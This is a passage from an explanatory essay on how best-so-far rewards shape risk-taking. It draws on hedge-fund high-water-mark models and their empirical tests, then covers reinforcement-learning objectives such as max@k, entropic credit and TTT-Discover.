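That condition depends on the performance fee being deducted from the fund, whereas an agent's reward isn't deducted from its score. Without the deduction, the condition in Drechsler's equations becomes η > 1, which is impossible, so the manager could increase expected pay without limit by taking more risk. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't guarantee moderate risk-taking under a best-so-far reward. It is enough in the worked example because the risky action lowers the score on average.

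In the hedge fund models, unlike in the example, the risky asset earns more on average than the safe one, so taking more risk also raises the fund's expected value. Drechsler uses "gambling" to mean taking more risk as the fund falls further below the high-water mark, whether or not the risk is worthwhile. The models are therefore better at predicting how an agent's appetite for risk changes with its shortfall than whether it will accept a lower average score.

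Drechsler's formula implies that a manager may take unproductive risks, because the manager's position in the risky asset grows without limit as that asset's advantage shrinks towards zero. A poorer investment makes the manager's future less valuable, and eventually this effect outweighs the lower return.

### Termination and what comes after it

Drechsler's full model adds a termination rule. Investors dismiss the manager when the fund falls to a fraction C of the mark, and the manager then receives an outside payoff, such as the value of starting another fund. Losses lengthen the wait for the next performance fee, which is a reason to take more risk, but they now also bring dismissal closer, which is usually a reason to take less.

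The manager's risky share becomes

π = (μ − r) / σ² × 1 / (1 − η) × (X − D) / X,

where X is the fund's value divided by the mark. The number D depends on the termination rule, the outside payoff and the manager's steady pay. If D is positive, the manager derisks as the fund falls. If D is negative, the manager gambles. If D is zero, the share is constant, as in Panageas and Westerfield's model.

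Without a management fee or random closures, Drechsler's expression for D simplifies to

D = (C − a) / (1 − a), with a = g^(1/η).

Here g is the outside payoff divided by the job's value to a manager at the high-water mark. The manager reduces risk when g is below C^η and gambles when g is above it.

The next table applies this formula with η = 0.9 and dismissal at half the mark. It gives the manager's risk relative to the constant level in Panageas and Westerfield's model.

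| Outside payoff (g) | At the mark | 25% below | 40% below | Approaching 50% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.536 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.56 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

A manager with no outside payoff takes half as much risk even at the high-water mark, and almost none when close to dismissal. The manager starts to gamble once the outside payoff is worth slightly more than half of what the job is worth at the mark.

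Drechsler also lets the manager leave voluntarily. This option increases risk-taking, but a manager who can take any amount of risk never uses it, because staying and taking more risk is better. Leaving can be the best choice only when something limits the risk, such as a cap on borrowing. In some of these cases, the manager first takes more risk as the fund falls and then leaves.

The version with limits is closer to reinforcement learning, where an agent has a restricted set of actions. If an agent can restart a task that is going badly, it may gamble and then abandon the attempt. A similar option could also explain the gambling in Jackwerth and Hodder's model, where the manager decides when to close the fund.

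Withdrawals encourage risk because they make the future less valuable to the manager. Drechsler considers investors who withdraw money faster once the fund drops below a certain level. The manager's risk-taking jumps at that level but is lower near the high-water mark, because the manager wants to avoid triggering the faster withdrawals.

### When survival is valuable

*The Economics of Hedge Funds* models a risk-neutral manager who has no outside payoff and earns a management fee of 2% of assets plus the usual 20% performance fee. Investors close the fund if it falls 31.5% below its high-water mark. Lan, Wang and Yang chose this threshold and the features of the investment so that the model would match the average and spread of borrowing in real hedge funds.

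At the high-water mark, the manager invests 3.18 times the fund's value in the risky strategy. Just above the closure threshold, the figure is 1.03, so the manager borrows almost nothing. About three-quarters of the manager's expected pay comes from the management fee, which stops if the fund closes.

An earlier version of the model in Lan, Wang and Yang (2011) shows how much the closure rule matters. In that version, the risky strategy becomes less profitable as the manager invests more in it. The table gives the investment at the mark under the same fees for a manager who owns 10% of the fund.

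| Investors close the fund when it falls to | Risky investment at the mark, as a multiple of the fund |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 25% of the mark | 4.71 |
| 50% of the mark | 2.71 |
| 75% of the mark | 0.30 |

Investing 5 times the fund creates the most combined value for investors and the manager. With no closure rule, the manager takes slightly too much risk, while under the strictest rule, the manager keeps 70% of the fund in safe assets and hardly uses the profitable strategy. A failure rule can similarly make a learning agent so cautious that it stops looking for better results.

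In the 2011 model without a closure rule, the manager's investment also rises as the fund gets closer to the mark, because the performance fee is more likely to pay out. So a larger shortfall doesn't always mean more risk.

### Whether steady pay encourages caution

Braun and Roche (2017), in *Hedge Fund Fee Structure and Risk Exposure*, find instead that a higher management fee increases risk-taking, and they explain that the fee insures part of the manager's income. They add a management fee to Panageas and Westerfield's model but do not include dismissal for poor performance. Their manager also takes more risk as the fund falls further below the high-water mark.

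In Drechsler's model, a management fee can increase or reduce risk-taking. It makes the job more worth keeping, which encourages caution when the manager is close to dismissal. But the fee also comes out of the fund and slows its growth, which encourages risk. In one of Drechsler's numerical examples, a higher fee increases risk near the high-water mark and reduces it near the termination point.

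Drechsler calculates the fee as a fraction of the high-water mark to make the equations solvable. A loss therefore doesn't reduce the fee unless the manager loses the job. Braun and Roche calculate it as a fraction of the fund's current value, so taking more risk raises the expected fee because the risky asset earns more on average.

When Braun and Roche assume that a fund manager is dismissed after a large loss, the manager takes less risk as the fund approaches the dismissal threshold. If the management fee is large and the threshold is low, the manager first takes more risk as the fund drops below the high-water mark, then less as dismissal gets closer.

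A fixed reward per step therefore encourages a learning agent to be cautious only if the agent can lose that reward. A reward proportional to the current score instead favours whichever action has the higher average score, so it would discourage the risky action in the worked example but encourage a risky action that improves the score on average.

### From contract terms to design choices

The next table restates the features of these models as choices a designer can make. "Exact" means the same reasoning applies directly to an agent that maximizes its expected total reward. "Analogy" means the direction of the effect probably carries over but the formulas don't.

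| Contract term | Design choice | Effect on the agent | Exact or analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Episode length | More gambling near the end | Exact for the last step, where a loss has no later cost; otherwise an analogy |
| Impatience, or a constant chance of closure | Discount factor, or a constant chance that the episode ends | More gambling when the future counts for less | Exact equivalence between the two; effect on the amount of risk is an analogy |
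| Dismissal at a fraction of the mark | Failure rule that ends the episode at a set shortfall | Less gambling while the agent has later reward to lose | Analogy |
| Outside payoff | Expected reward after a reset, if it counts towards the same total | More gambling when a reset is worth more | Exact |
| Faster withdrawals after losses | Fewer steps or a smaller budget after poor results | More gambling once the cut takes effect | Analogy |
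| Management fee | Steady reward for staying in play | Less gambling if failure ends the payments | Analogy, because the fee comes out of the fund |
| Limit on borrowing | Restricted set of actions | Less extreme risks, but giving up may become worthwhile | Analogy |
| Size of the performance fee | Scale of the reward | None, if the agent has no other reward | Doesn't carry over |

The worked example shows how large some of these effects can be.

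The agent can save its gamble for the last step only if it can tell which step is the last. It may be able to tell even without a step counter in its observations, for example if it can see its remaining budget. Some training programs add an estimate of future reward when an episode reaches its time limit, as if the task continued, so an agent trained this way still has something to lose on the last step.

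*Discount factor.* With two steps left at the mark, a loss lowers the expected return by 1.5γ, which is below the threshold of 0.71 when γ is less than about 0.48. Few designers use a factor that low for single steps. But if recovering from a loss takes 100 steps, even a factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward after recovery to 37% of its size, so the agent gives much less weight to recovering.

If the episode ends whenever the shortfall reaches 5, the value of gambling for an agent 2 points below the mark with three steps left falls from 1.84 to 1.65, the same as the value of playing safe. The rule has no effect on the last step, because the agent has no later reward to lose. To discourage gambling on that step, the designer would have to add a penalty for failing or for the loss.

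*Value after a reset.* If the agent needs one step to return to the mark, a loss reduces its future reward by 1 when at least three steps remain, and it plays safe. If returning takes no steps, it gambles. A short delay after a reset can therefore be enough to prevent gambling. In standard training, each episode has its own total, so the start of the next episode doesn't count as an outside payoff. An agent that fails early loses the reward it could have earned in the remaining steps and gains nothing from the new start.

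Stopping weak attempts early saves computing time, but letting them continue with fewer steps can encourage gambling. An agent that is one point below the mark with three steps left plays safe. If the designer takes away a step because the agent is below the mark, it has two steps left and gambles.

*Steady reward.* Suppose again that a shortfall of 5 ends the episode, and that the agent earns a fixed reward after each step it survives. On the last step, if the agent is at the mark, the safe action is better when this reward exceeds 0.71. One point below the mark, the threshold rises to 1.71 because the safe action no longer sets a new record. Without the failure rule, the agent would receive the fixed reward whatever it did, so the reward wouldn't affect its choice.

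The analogies are weaker where the size and timing of bets matter. The managers in the models without a fixed end date bet a fraction of the fund, so after losing half of it they need a 100% gain to recover. In the worked example, the agent can make up for a loss of 5 with five safe steps, whatever its score. The managers also trade continuously and can reduce their risk gradually as they approach dismissal. An agent that can lose 5 points in one step might pass the failure threshold before it can become more cautious.

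### Whether trained agents behave this way

No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions by training agents with a best-so-far reward and varying the steps left, the shortfall and the failure rule. Economists have compared the predictions with the records of hedge fund managers.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on related questions. Nägele and colleagues' two-step problem included a gamble, but its objective was the lower of two rewards. Veviurko and colleagues tested whether agents reached a goal, not whether they took more risk when behind or short of time.

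The worked example could serve as a simple test because the best action is known in every situation, though some of its predictions would be easier to confirm than others. On the last step at the mark, the risky action is better by 0.5, but its reward has a standard deviation of 2.3. An agent that averaged the results would need about 84 tries before the difference was twice the standard error. Three points below the mark with four steps left, the advantage is only 0.03, and many agents would probably never learn it.

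## Checking the prediction against hedge fund managers and laboratory subjects

Hedge fund records allow a partial test of these predictions. If the performance fee works like a single payment on a fixed date, managers moderately below the high-water mark should take more risk. If managers expect to earn fees for many more years, the mark should have little effect on their risk-taking.

A fund produces only twelve monthly returns a year, too few to trace how its risk changes with each rise and fall in its value. Most studies therefore compare the volatility of its returns in the first half of the year with that in the second. Volatile funds are more likely to end June far above or below the mark because their values move more, and an unusually volatile half-year tends to precede a calmer one. Andrews and Gadgil found that nearly half of any extra volatility in the first six months disappeared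 in the next six. Researchers who ignore this could mistake the drop for a decision by the manager.

Higher volatility also isn't enough to show gambling, which requires accepting a lower expected result. Only a few studies measure the effect on returns as well as on volatility.

### Studies based on voluntary reporting

Most research uses commercial databases, to which funds report voluntarily. In *Conditions for Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Park found that managers adjusted risk according to their fund's rank among other funds rather than its distance from the high-water mark, which they had not expected. The abstract of a later version, *Careers and Survival* (2000), adds that poor performers increased volatility, but Andrews and Gadgil read the article published in 2001 as showing little change among poor performers.

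Brown and colleagues may have missed a response to the high-water mark because of how they estimated it. Holland, Kazemi and Li (2010), in *Compensation Options, Managerial Incentives, and Risk Taking in Hedge Funds*, point out that Brown and colleagues counted a fund as above its mark if it had a positive return for the year. A fund that lost 20% one year and gained 5% the next would count as above its mark, although it was still well below it.

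*Locking in the Profits or Putting it All on Black?* (Clare and Motson, 2009) used data on 4,990 funds from 1994 to 2007. It estimated each fund's high-water mark from the fund's whole history and compared its change in volatility with the median change for its strategy. Funds between 5% above the mark and 10% below it at the end of June then increased risk more than their peers. Funds further below the mark reduced risk, as did funds more than 15% above it, whose managers may have been protecting a fee they had nearly earned.

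In this study too, a fund's rank mattered more than whether it was below its high-water mark. Funds with below-median returns had about 31% higher odds of increasing risk than funds with above-median returns. Being below the high-water mark raised the odds by only about 10%, and in 2005 the relationship was reversed and statistically significant.

When Clare and Motson measured performance at the end of August instead of June, even funds far below their high-water mark increased risk over the rest of the year. This fits the prediction of more gambling near a payment date, except that funds up to 15% above the mark also increased risk.

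Holland and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rank. In their 6,419 observations from 1994 to 2008, a below-median return had no effect on volatility by itself. Funds more than 10% below their three-year high increased volatility compared with funds closer to their high. The difference was small (about 0.06 standard deviations of the volatility measure) and reliable only for smaller funds.

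*Effort, Risk and Walkaway Under High Water Mark Contracts* (Chakraborty and Ray, 2008) compared funds that needed a 10% gain to reach the mark with funds already there. Over the next six months, the funds below the mark had a 1.6% higher standard deviation of monthly returns and up to 2.8% lower returns. They were also twice as likely to close. Chakraborty and Ray interpret the lower returns as a sign of reduced effort, but a manager with little skill could also fall below the mark and then keep performing badly.

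de Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, tried to rule out such explanations. A market downturn pushes some investment strategies further below the mark than others, and no single manager controls the market. They used these movements to approximate a random assignment of distances from the mark among 3,845 funds between 1994 and 2006. Being 15% below the mark, the average for funds below it, increased risk by 50% and reduced returns by 2.3 percentage points. Under the assumptions of their model, excessive risk caused about four-fifths of the lost return and reduced effort the rest.

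This is the strongest evidence of gambling among fund managers. Its main weakness is that a market downturn can make a fund's returns more volatile even if the manager changes nothing. De Figueiredo and colleagues also compared funds with different fee terms, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Managers far below the high-water mark took less risk than those moderately below it. De Figueiredo and colleagues explain this without assuming a dismissal rule. In their account, a manager far below the mark has little chance of earning the fee, so extra risk brings little benefit but still lowers the expected return.

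Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, found that poor performers increased risk less when the contract had a high-water mark, when the fund was in little danger of closing, and when the manager had invested a significant amount of personal money. The high-water mark result agrees with the worked example, in which the agent gambles on every step if the task returns it to the mark after each loss. Similarly, a loss costs a manager less when the contract has no high-water mark.

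The result on closure is harder to reconcile with derisking, unless the managers in danger of dismissal had good prospects elsewhere, as Drechsler's model allows.

### The case for no effect

*Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk-Taking of Hedge Funds* (Jackwerth, 2020) found that hedge funds' risk-taking barely responds to the high-water mark. It uses 721,000 monthly returns from about 12,000 funds between 1994 and 2018. Jackwerth divided each return by the fund's own long-run volatility to make cautious and aggressive funds comparable, then estimated the average risk for each month of the year and each distance from the mark.

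Hedge funds took almost the same risk at every distance from the high-water mark, except that funds far below it took more, mainly in October and to a lesser extent in May. Risk did not rise just below the mark or fall just above it. In one database, 62% of funds had their annual audit at the end of December and 6% at the end of June. Jackwerth suggests that managers took these risks early enough for the results to count in the audit, which determines their pay.

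Jackwerth attributes the lack of a response near the high-water mark to managers expecting fees in later years. His model with Hodder gives a similar pattern when the manager has a five-year contract. However, it also predicts that managers will become very cautious just before dismissal, which the data don't show. Poorly performing funds often stop reporting, so the databases may lack the returns that would reveal this caution.

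### Confidential filings

Andrews and Gadgil avoided much of this reporting problem by using Form PF, a confidential filing that US regulators require from private fund advisers. Their sample covers 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022, mostly from funds large enough that they must file every quarter. The median fund held $1.1 billion, compared with $67 million in Holland and colleagues' sample.

The researchers had to estimate the funds' high-water marks from past returns, assuming that each fund started at its mark. They then measured the change in the standard deviation of monthly returns between the two halves of the year, adjusting for earlier volatility, money flowing in or out, the year and the strategy.

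The table gives their main results in percentage points. For comparison, the average standard deviation was 4%. The rows on withdrawals and borrowing combine two estimates from the same regression, so they are approximate.

| Comparison at midyear | Additional rise in monthly volatility |
|---|---|
| Below the mark, compared with above it | 0.1 |
| Worst-performing fifth, compared with the middle three-fifths | 0.4 |
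| Best-performing fifth, compared with the middle three-fifths | 0.2 |
| Below the mark, if investors can withdraw nothing within 30 days | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Below the mark, if investors can withdraw everything within 30 days | 0.3 |
| Below the mark, if the fund doesn't borrow | 0.2 |
| Below the mark, if the fund borrows | 0.1 |

The response to the high-water mark is therefore real but small, about one-fortieth of average volatility. A response that small could easily look flat on Jackwerth's scale, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The 50% increase that de Figueiredo and colleagues report is much harder to reconcile with either study.

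The response also varied from year to year. Funds below the mark increased volatility more than other funds in seven of the ten years. The difference reached 0.8 percentage points in 2022, but in 2020 funds above the mark had the larger increase. Markets crashed in March 2020, so the reversal may reflect how different funds recovered from the crash more than their managers' choices.

The results for relative performance form a U-shape, with the best and worst performers increasing risk more than those in the middle. To explain this, Andrews and Gadgil cite earlier work on mutual funds, which suggests that managers who have done very badly may take risks to avoid dismissal, while the most successful feel secure enough to try for more. The increase among the best performers was less consistent. It appeared mainly in three types of strategy, and in 2022 the best performers increased risk less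 than those in the middle.

Managers' response to the high-water mark depended heavily on withdrawal terms. In more than half of the fund-years, investors could withdraw nothing within 30 days, and in those fund-years, falling below the mark had almost no effect. This suggests that managers were responding more to the threat of withdrawals than to the performance fee. But managers who could sell their funds' investments quickly also responded more strongly to the mark. If those funds also tend to offer easier withdrawals, part of the difference may come from how quickly a manager can change the portfolio.

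Funds that borrowed responded less, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that lenders may monitor these funds or force them to reduce their debts. The worst-performing fifth of funds still increased their leverage, including derivatives and other off-balance-sheet positions, by about 10 percentage points more than other funds.

These results may differ from those of Brown and colleagues for several reasons. Managers who report voluntarily can leave out bad months or spread a loss over several months, which makes returns look less volatile after a loss and could hide an increase in risk. The filings also cover larger, more established funds and a later period. Andrews and Gadgil don't establish which of these differences matters most. Their study appears to be the latest large test of how managers respond to the high-water mark, as no 2025 or 2026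 study of fund data seems to have repeated it.

### A losing random walk

In a laboratory, researchers can change the payment rule and keep everything else the same. *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2020) did this with 240 students. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by one point four times a second. The student could stop at any time within 90 seconds and keep the current value, but had to stop if the number reached zero. A fall was always more likely than a rise, so stopping immediately gave the highest expected value.

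Under contest pay, the student who stopped at the higher value in each pair won €1.50. A student who stops immediately, at 15, wins half the time against a rival who does the same. If the chance of a rise is 47% and the student instead plays until the number reaches 16 or zero, the student beats that rival about 87% of the time, ignoring the time limit. This strategy raises the student's expected pay even though it lowers the average final value from 15 to 13.9, because a student who loses by 15 points is paid the same as one who loses by one.

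The students also played under linear pay, where the chance of winning the prize was the final value divided by 30. Students had no reason to continue under this rule, because each point gained or lost changed the chance of winning by the same amount. Every student played ten rounds under each rule, and half started with linear pay. Different groups faced different odds. The table covers the last five rounds under each rule.

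| Chance of a rise at each move | Rounds in which students kept playing: contest pay | Linear pay | Average final value: contest pay | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.69 | 14.24 |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.86 | 12.73 |
| 33.75% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.70 | 14.36 |

Under contest pay, students kept playing a losing game and lost most at the middle odds, as the theory predicts. They lose little by playing on when the odds are nearly even, and they soon stop when the odds are very poor. But students behaved much the same under linear pay, and with the worst odds they kept playing more often than under contest pay. Embrey and colleagues conclude that many students had an inclination to take risks that was separate from the payment rule. They suggest that short-sighted decisions, combined with an enjoyment of gambling that fades as play continues, could explain the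 pattern.

Contest pay resembles a best-so-far reward in that a bad result reduces pay no more than a slightly disappointing one. However, it compares the final value with a rival's, not with the student's own earlier best. Winning by one point also pays as much as winning by ten, so contest pay is closer to a record bonus than to a plain best-so-far reward. An agent with a plain best-so-far reward would have no reason to stop. With a 47% chance of a rise, playing to the end would raise its best value by roughly 6 points on average, and later falls would not reduce its reward.

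Embrey and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, in which finance professionals took more risk whether they competed for money or only for rank. Students took more risk only when money was at stake. Concern for rank could therefore explain some of the risk-taking in hedge funds even if fees and withdrawals had no effect.

### What carries over to a learning agent

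Hedge fund managers propose their own fee terms when a fund opens, and investors then decide whether to invest, according to Agarwal, Daniel and Naik's *Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance*. The paper reports higher returns in funds with high-water marks and attributes them to better incentives. But skilled managers may be more willing to accept a high-water mark because they expect to exceed it. Cautious managers might also prefer one, which would weaken Aragon and Nanda's evidence that the mark itself restrains risk. A designer of learning agents can avoid this self-selection by assigning different rewards to otherwise identical agents.

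A manager's other income also affects risk-taking. Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Risking or Derisking*, estimate from data for 1994 to 2015 that about 40% of a manager's expected pay comes from future management fees, about 30% from future performance fees, and the rest from the manager's own investment. Managers took less risk when management fees made up a larger share. Monthly volatility was 0.24 percentage points lower at the 90th percentile of that share than at the 10th, a difference more than twice as large as the rise that Andrews and Gadgil found below the high-water mark.

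An agent with a plain best-so-far reward has no such income to protect. It also has no clients who might leave, a threat that seems to encourage managers to take risks. The first difference would make the agent take more risk than managers do, and the second would make it take less, so a designer can't predict from the small response among managers how strongly an agent will respond.

Jackwerth's managers could expect further years of fees, so the nearly flat pattern in their risk-taking is most relevant to an agent with many steps left. The increases in risk in October and May are more relevant to an agent near the end of an episode, although they occurred only in funds far below the high-water mark.

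The caution of managers far below the mark may not carry over to agents at all, because managers still have reasons to care about the fund's value when they can't earn a performance fee. In the worked example, an agent 6 points below the mark with one step left earns nothing whichever action it chooses. The reward gives it no reason to be cautious or to gamble, so its choice depends on what it happened to learn in other situations.

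The results from Aragon and Nanda and from Yin and Zhang support the more general prediction that people take less risk when a loss would cost them more future pay. That prediction depends on the payment rule, so it should also apply to an agent that has learned to account for later reward. The students' enjoyment of gambling and the professionals' concern for rank are findings about people and may not apply to such an agent.

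Learning agents can take poor risks under any reward, though, because many training methods make them try random actions. Embrey and colleagues could see from linear pay how much risk the students took without the contest, and an agent trained on its final score could provide the same comparison for a best-so-far reward.

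## Setting the appetite for risk when only the best attempt counts

So far, risk-taking has mostly been an unwanted side effect of the reward. But a mathematician who needs one proof, or a chemist who needs one molecule, loses little from ninety-nine failures that use few resources if the hundredth attempt succeeds. In such cases the designer wants the agent to take risks and has to decide how much risk to encourage.

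### Two objectives that favour high scores

The max@k objective is the average best score among k independent attempts:

max@k = E[max(s₁, s₂, …, s_k)],

where s₁ to s_k are the scores and E is the expected value. With pass-or-fail scores it becomes pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt passes. If each attempt passes with probability w, this chance is 1 − (1 − w)^k.

The entropic objective is

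(1/β) × ln E[e^(βs)].

The objective averages the exponential of the score, which gives high scores extra influence, and then converts the result back to the original scale. The weight β sets the appetite for risk. As Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, the objective approaches the ordinary average as β falls to 0 and the highest possible score as β grows. For small β, it is roughly the average plus β/2 times the variance.

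Suppose policy A always scores 0.6, while policy B scores 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| max@k with k = 2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| max@k with k = 4 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| max@k with k = 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| max@k with k = 10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Entropic with β = 2 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Entropic with β = 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Entropic with β = 8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

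B's average reward is a third of A's, but B scores higher under max@k when k is at least 5, and under the entropic objective when β is above about 3.8.

k is the number of attempts the designer can make and check, whereas β has no such direct meaning and depends on the units of the score. If scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, B would win at a β of 0.038 or more, but k would still have to be at least 5.

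The objectives also differ in whether they reward varied attempts. A policy that uses A's approach 30% of the time and B's otherwise has a max@5 of 0.78, better than either approach alone, because a group of five attempts usually includes a 0.6 to fall back on. Under the entropic objective, mixing the two never beats the better one, because the mixture's average exponentiated reward lies between those of the two approaches. So on a single task, the entropic objective provides no lasting incentive to keep attempts varied.

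### Crediting the best answer in a group

To train a language model by reinforcement learning, researchers usually sample a group of answers from it to the same question and score each one. An answer's advantage is ordinarily its score minus the group's average. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

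A simple way to train for max@k is to credit every answer in a group of k with the group's best score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call the resulting problem "hitchhiking", where a poor answer becomes more likely just because it shared a group with a good one. In a group of eight, one good answer can make seven poor ones more likely. When they trained a small model on mathematics this way, its results got worse as k rose from 2 to 4 to 8.

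Zhang and colleagues instead calculate each answer's individual contribution. With pass-or-fail scores, a correct answer gets a credit of k(1 − w)^(k−1) and a wrong one gets none. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes this factor as k times the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. With k = 10, it is 6.3 for a question the model gets right 5% of the time (w = 0.05) and 0.02 for one it gets right half the time (w = 0.5). Training therefore concentrates on hard questions. The model still learns nothing from a question it never gets right, because no answer earns credit.

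In practice w is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the factor from the other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, 4 of them correct, and k is 4. For each correct answer, there are 455 ways to choose three of the other 15, and 220 of them include no correct answer, so each correct answer gets a factor of 4 × 220/455, or about 1.9. They recommend writing at least 2k answers per question. They also found that a model tended to do best at pass@k when trained with the same k.

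With continuous scores, an answer's credit is its average gain over the best of k − 1 others. The next table shows this credit for the scores 90, 115, 120 and 130 from the first example, with k = 2. The ordinary credit is the score minus the average of the other three scores.

| Score | Ordinary credit | Average gain over one other answer | Centred max@2 credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | −31.7 | 0 | −5.0 |
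| 115 | 1.7 | 8.3 | −5.0 |
| 120 | 8.3 | 11.7 | −1.7 |
| 130 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 11.7 |

The credits in the third column are never negative, so training raises the probability of almost every answer it samples, which makes the training signal noisy. Takashiro and colleagues proposed the credits in the last column. Each is the average best score of the pairs that include the answer minus the average best score of the pairs that don't. These credits always add up to zero, and on average they still push the policy towards a higher max@k.

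Takashiro and colleagues trained models with k = 2 to compare this method with the one from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, which uses uncentred credits. By the end of training, the estimated noise in the signal was 77.4% lower with this method. Pass@256 was 5.2% higher for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4% higher for one with 3 billion. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts at each question.

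Zhang and colleagues regard credits that are never negative as an advantage, because negative ones can destabilize training. But when Jiang and colleagues tested *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, they found that without negative credits the model's answers quickly lost their variety and its results were poor. The evidence so far favours centred credits, although neither Jiang and colleagues nor Takashiro and colleagues tested RSPO itself.

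### Accuracy with one attempt and with 32

Jiang and colleagues trained language models on the entropic objective by changing only the credit, which becomes

(1/β) × (e^(βs) / average of e^(βs) in the group − 1).

With β = 2, a single correct answer among 16 gets a credit of 2.14, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training. A single wrong answer among 16 gets −0.43 instead of −0.94. The model therefore learns more from a rare success and less from a rare mistake.

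The first test used a simple problem with 100 options. The best option was worth 1, but the policy started with a strong preference for one worth 0.6. It stayed with that option when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was 4 or higher, although very high values of β slowed it down.

They then trained several language models and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. For three of the models, the table gives the average percentage of problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with 32 (pass@32).

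| Model | Before training: pass@1 / pass@32 | Ordinary GRPO | Entropic objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The entropic objective raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 percentage points over ordinary training without reducing pass@1, which rose by 2 to 3 points for the two larger models. Two methods that train directly for pass@k scored higher on pass@32 for the 7B model, at 49.8% and 51.0%, but their pass@1 was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues say this is because those methods stop giving credit once the model answers a question reliably enough.

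Ordinary training can itself sacrifice variety. It raised the pass@1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 9.9% to 11.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

The entropic objective helped the 7B model solve more problems, but the averages don't show that it also led to occasional mistakes on easy ones. Jiang and colleagues took many samples per problem. Of all the problems, 8% went from never solved under ordinary training to solved up to 40% of the time under the entropic objective, while 3% moved the other way. But 3% went from always solved to solved only some of the time, compared with 1% in the opposite direction.

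### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, presents TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on a single problem, whereas Jiang and colleagues' models have to answer many different questions. Each training step has 512 attempts, divided into eight groups of 64, and each group has its own starting solution. The method uses a version of the entropic formula to assign credit to each attempt, comparing it only with others in its group. A small penalty keeps the model close to its original form.

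Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose a fixed β. A high value made early training unstable, while a low one gave almost no credit to the small improvements that come later. So their method sets β separately for each group of 64 attempts. It raises β until the attempts' weights have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights, the same as if half the attempts shared all the weight equally.

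Suppose 63 attempts get the same score and one does better. The better one receives about 31% of the weight whether it leads by 1 or by 0.01, because β rises from about 3.4 for the larger lead to 336 for the smaller one. A small improvement late in training therefore still affects training, as would a measurement error of the same size.

The second part of the method is reuse. Most attempts modify an earlier solution instead of starting from nothing, and the method picks the starting solutions with the highest values of

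Q + c × R × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n).

Q is the best score reached by building on this solution, or the solution's own score if the method hasn't built on it yet. P is larger for solutions that rank higher, n counts how often the method has built on this solution or its descendants, and T counts how often it has built on any solution. R is the range of scores found so far, and c is a constant. The second term makes the method more likely to try good solutions it has rarely used. Earlier versions of this formula used the average result for Q, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best.

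Reuse puts the agent in the same position as the agent in the earlier worked example, where the task returns it to the mark after every loss. A failed attempt doesn't harm the solutions already found, so the agent can gamble every time.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, gpt-oss-120b, without training or reuse. A TTT-Discover run cost about $500. The table shows the results alongside the best human and AI results as of January 2026.

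| Task | Better result | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 plain attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation bound | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix kernel on an A100 (microseconds) | Lower | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
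| Matrix kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Attention kernel on an AMD chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| Programming contest: geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest: planning (millions) | Higher | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Removing noise from gene data | Higher | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

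TTT-Discover beat plain sampling on every task in the table and set a new record on all but two, the second autocorrelation bound and the attention kernel. The margins vary greatly. It more than halved the best human time on the A100 but won the geometry contest by 65 points out of 567,000. In that contest it started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. In the gene-data task, a search program that didn't train the model had already reached 0.70 with the same number of attempts. On Erdős's problem, plain sampling also beat the previous record.

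### Separating the objective from reuse

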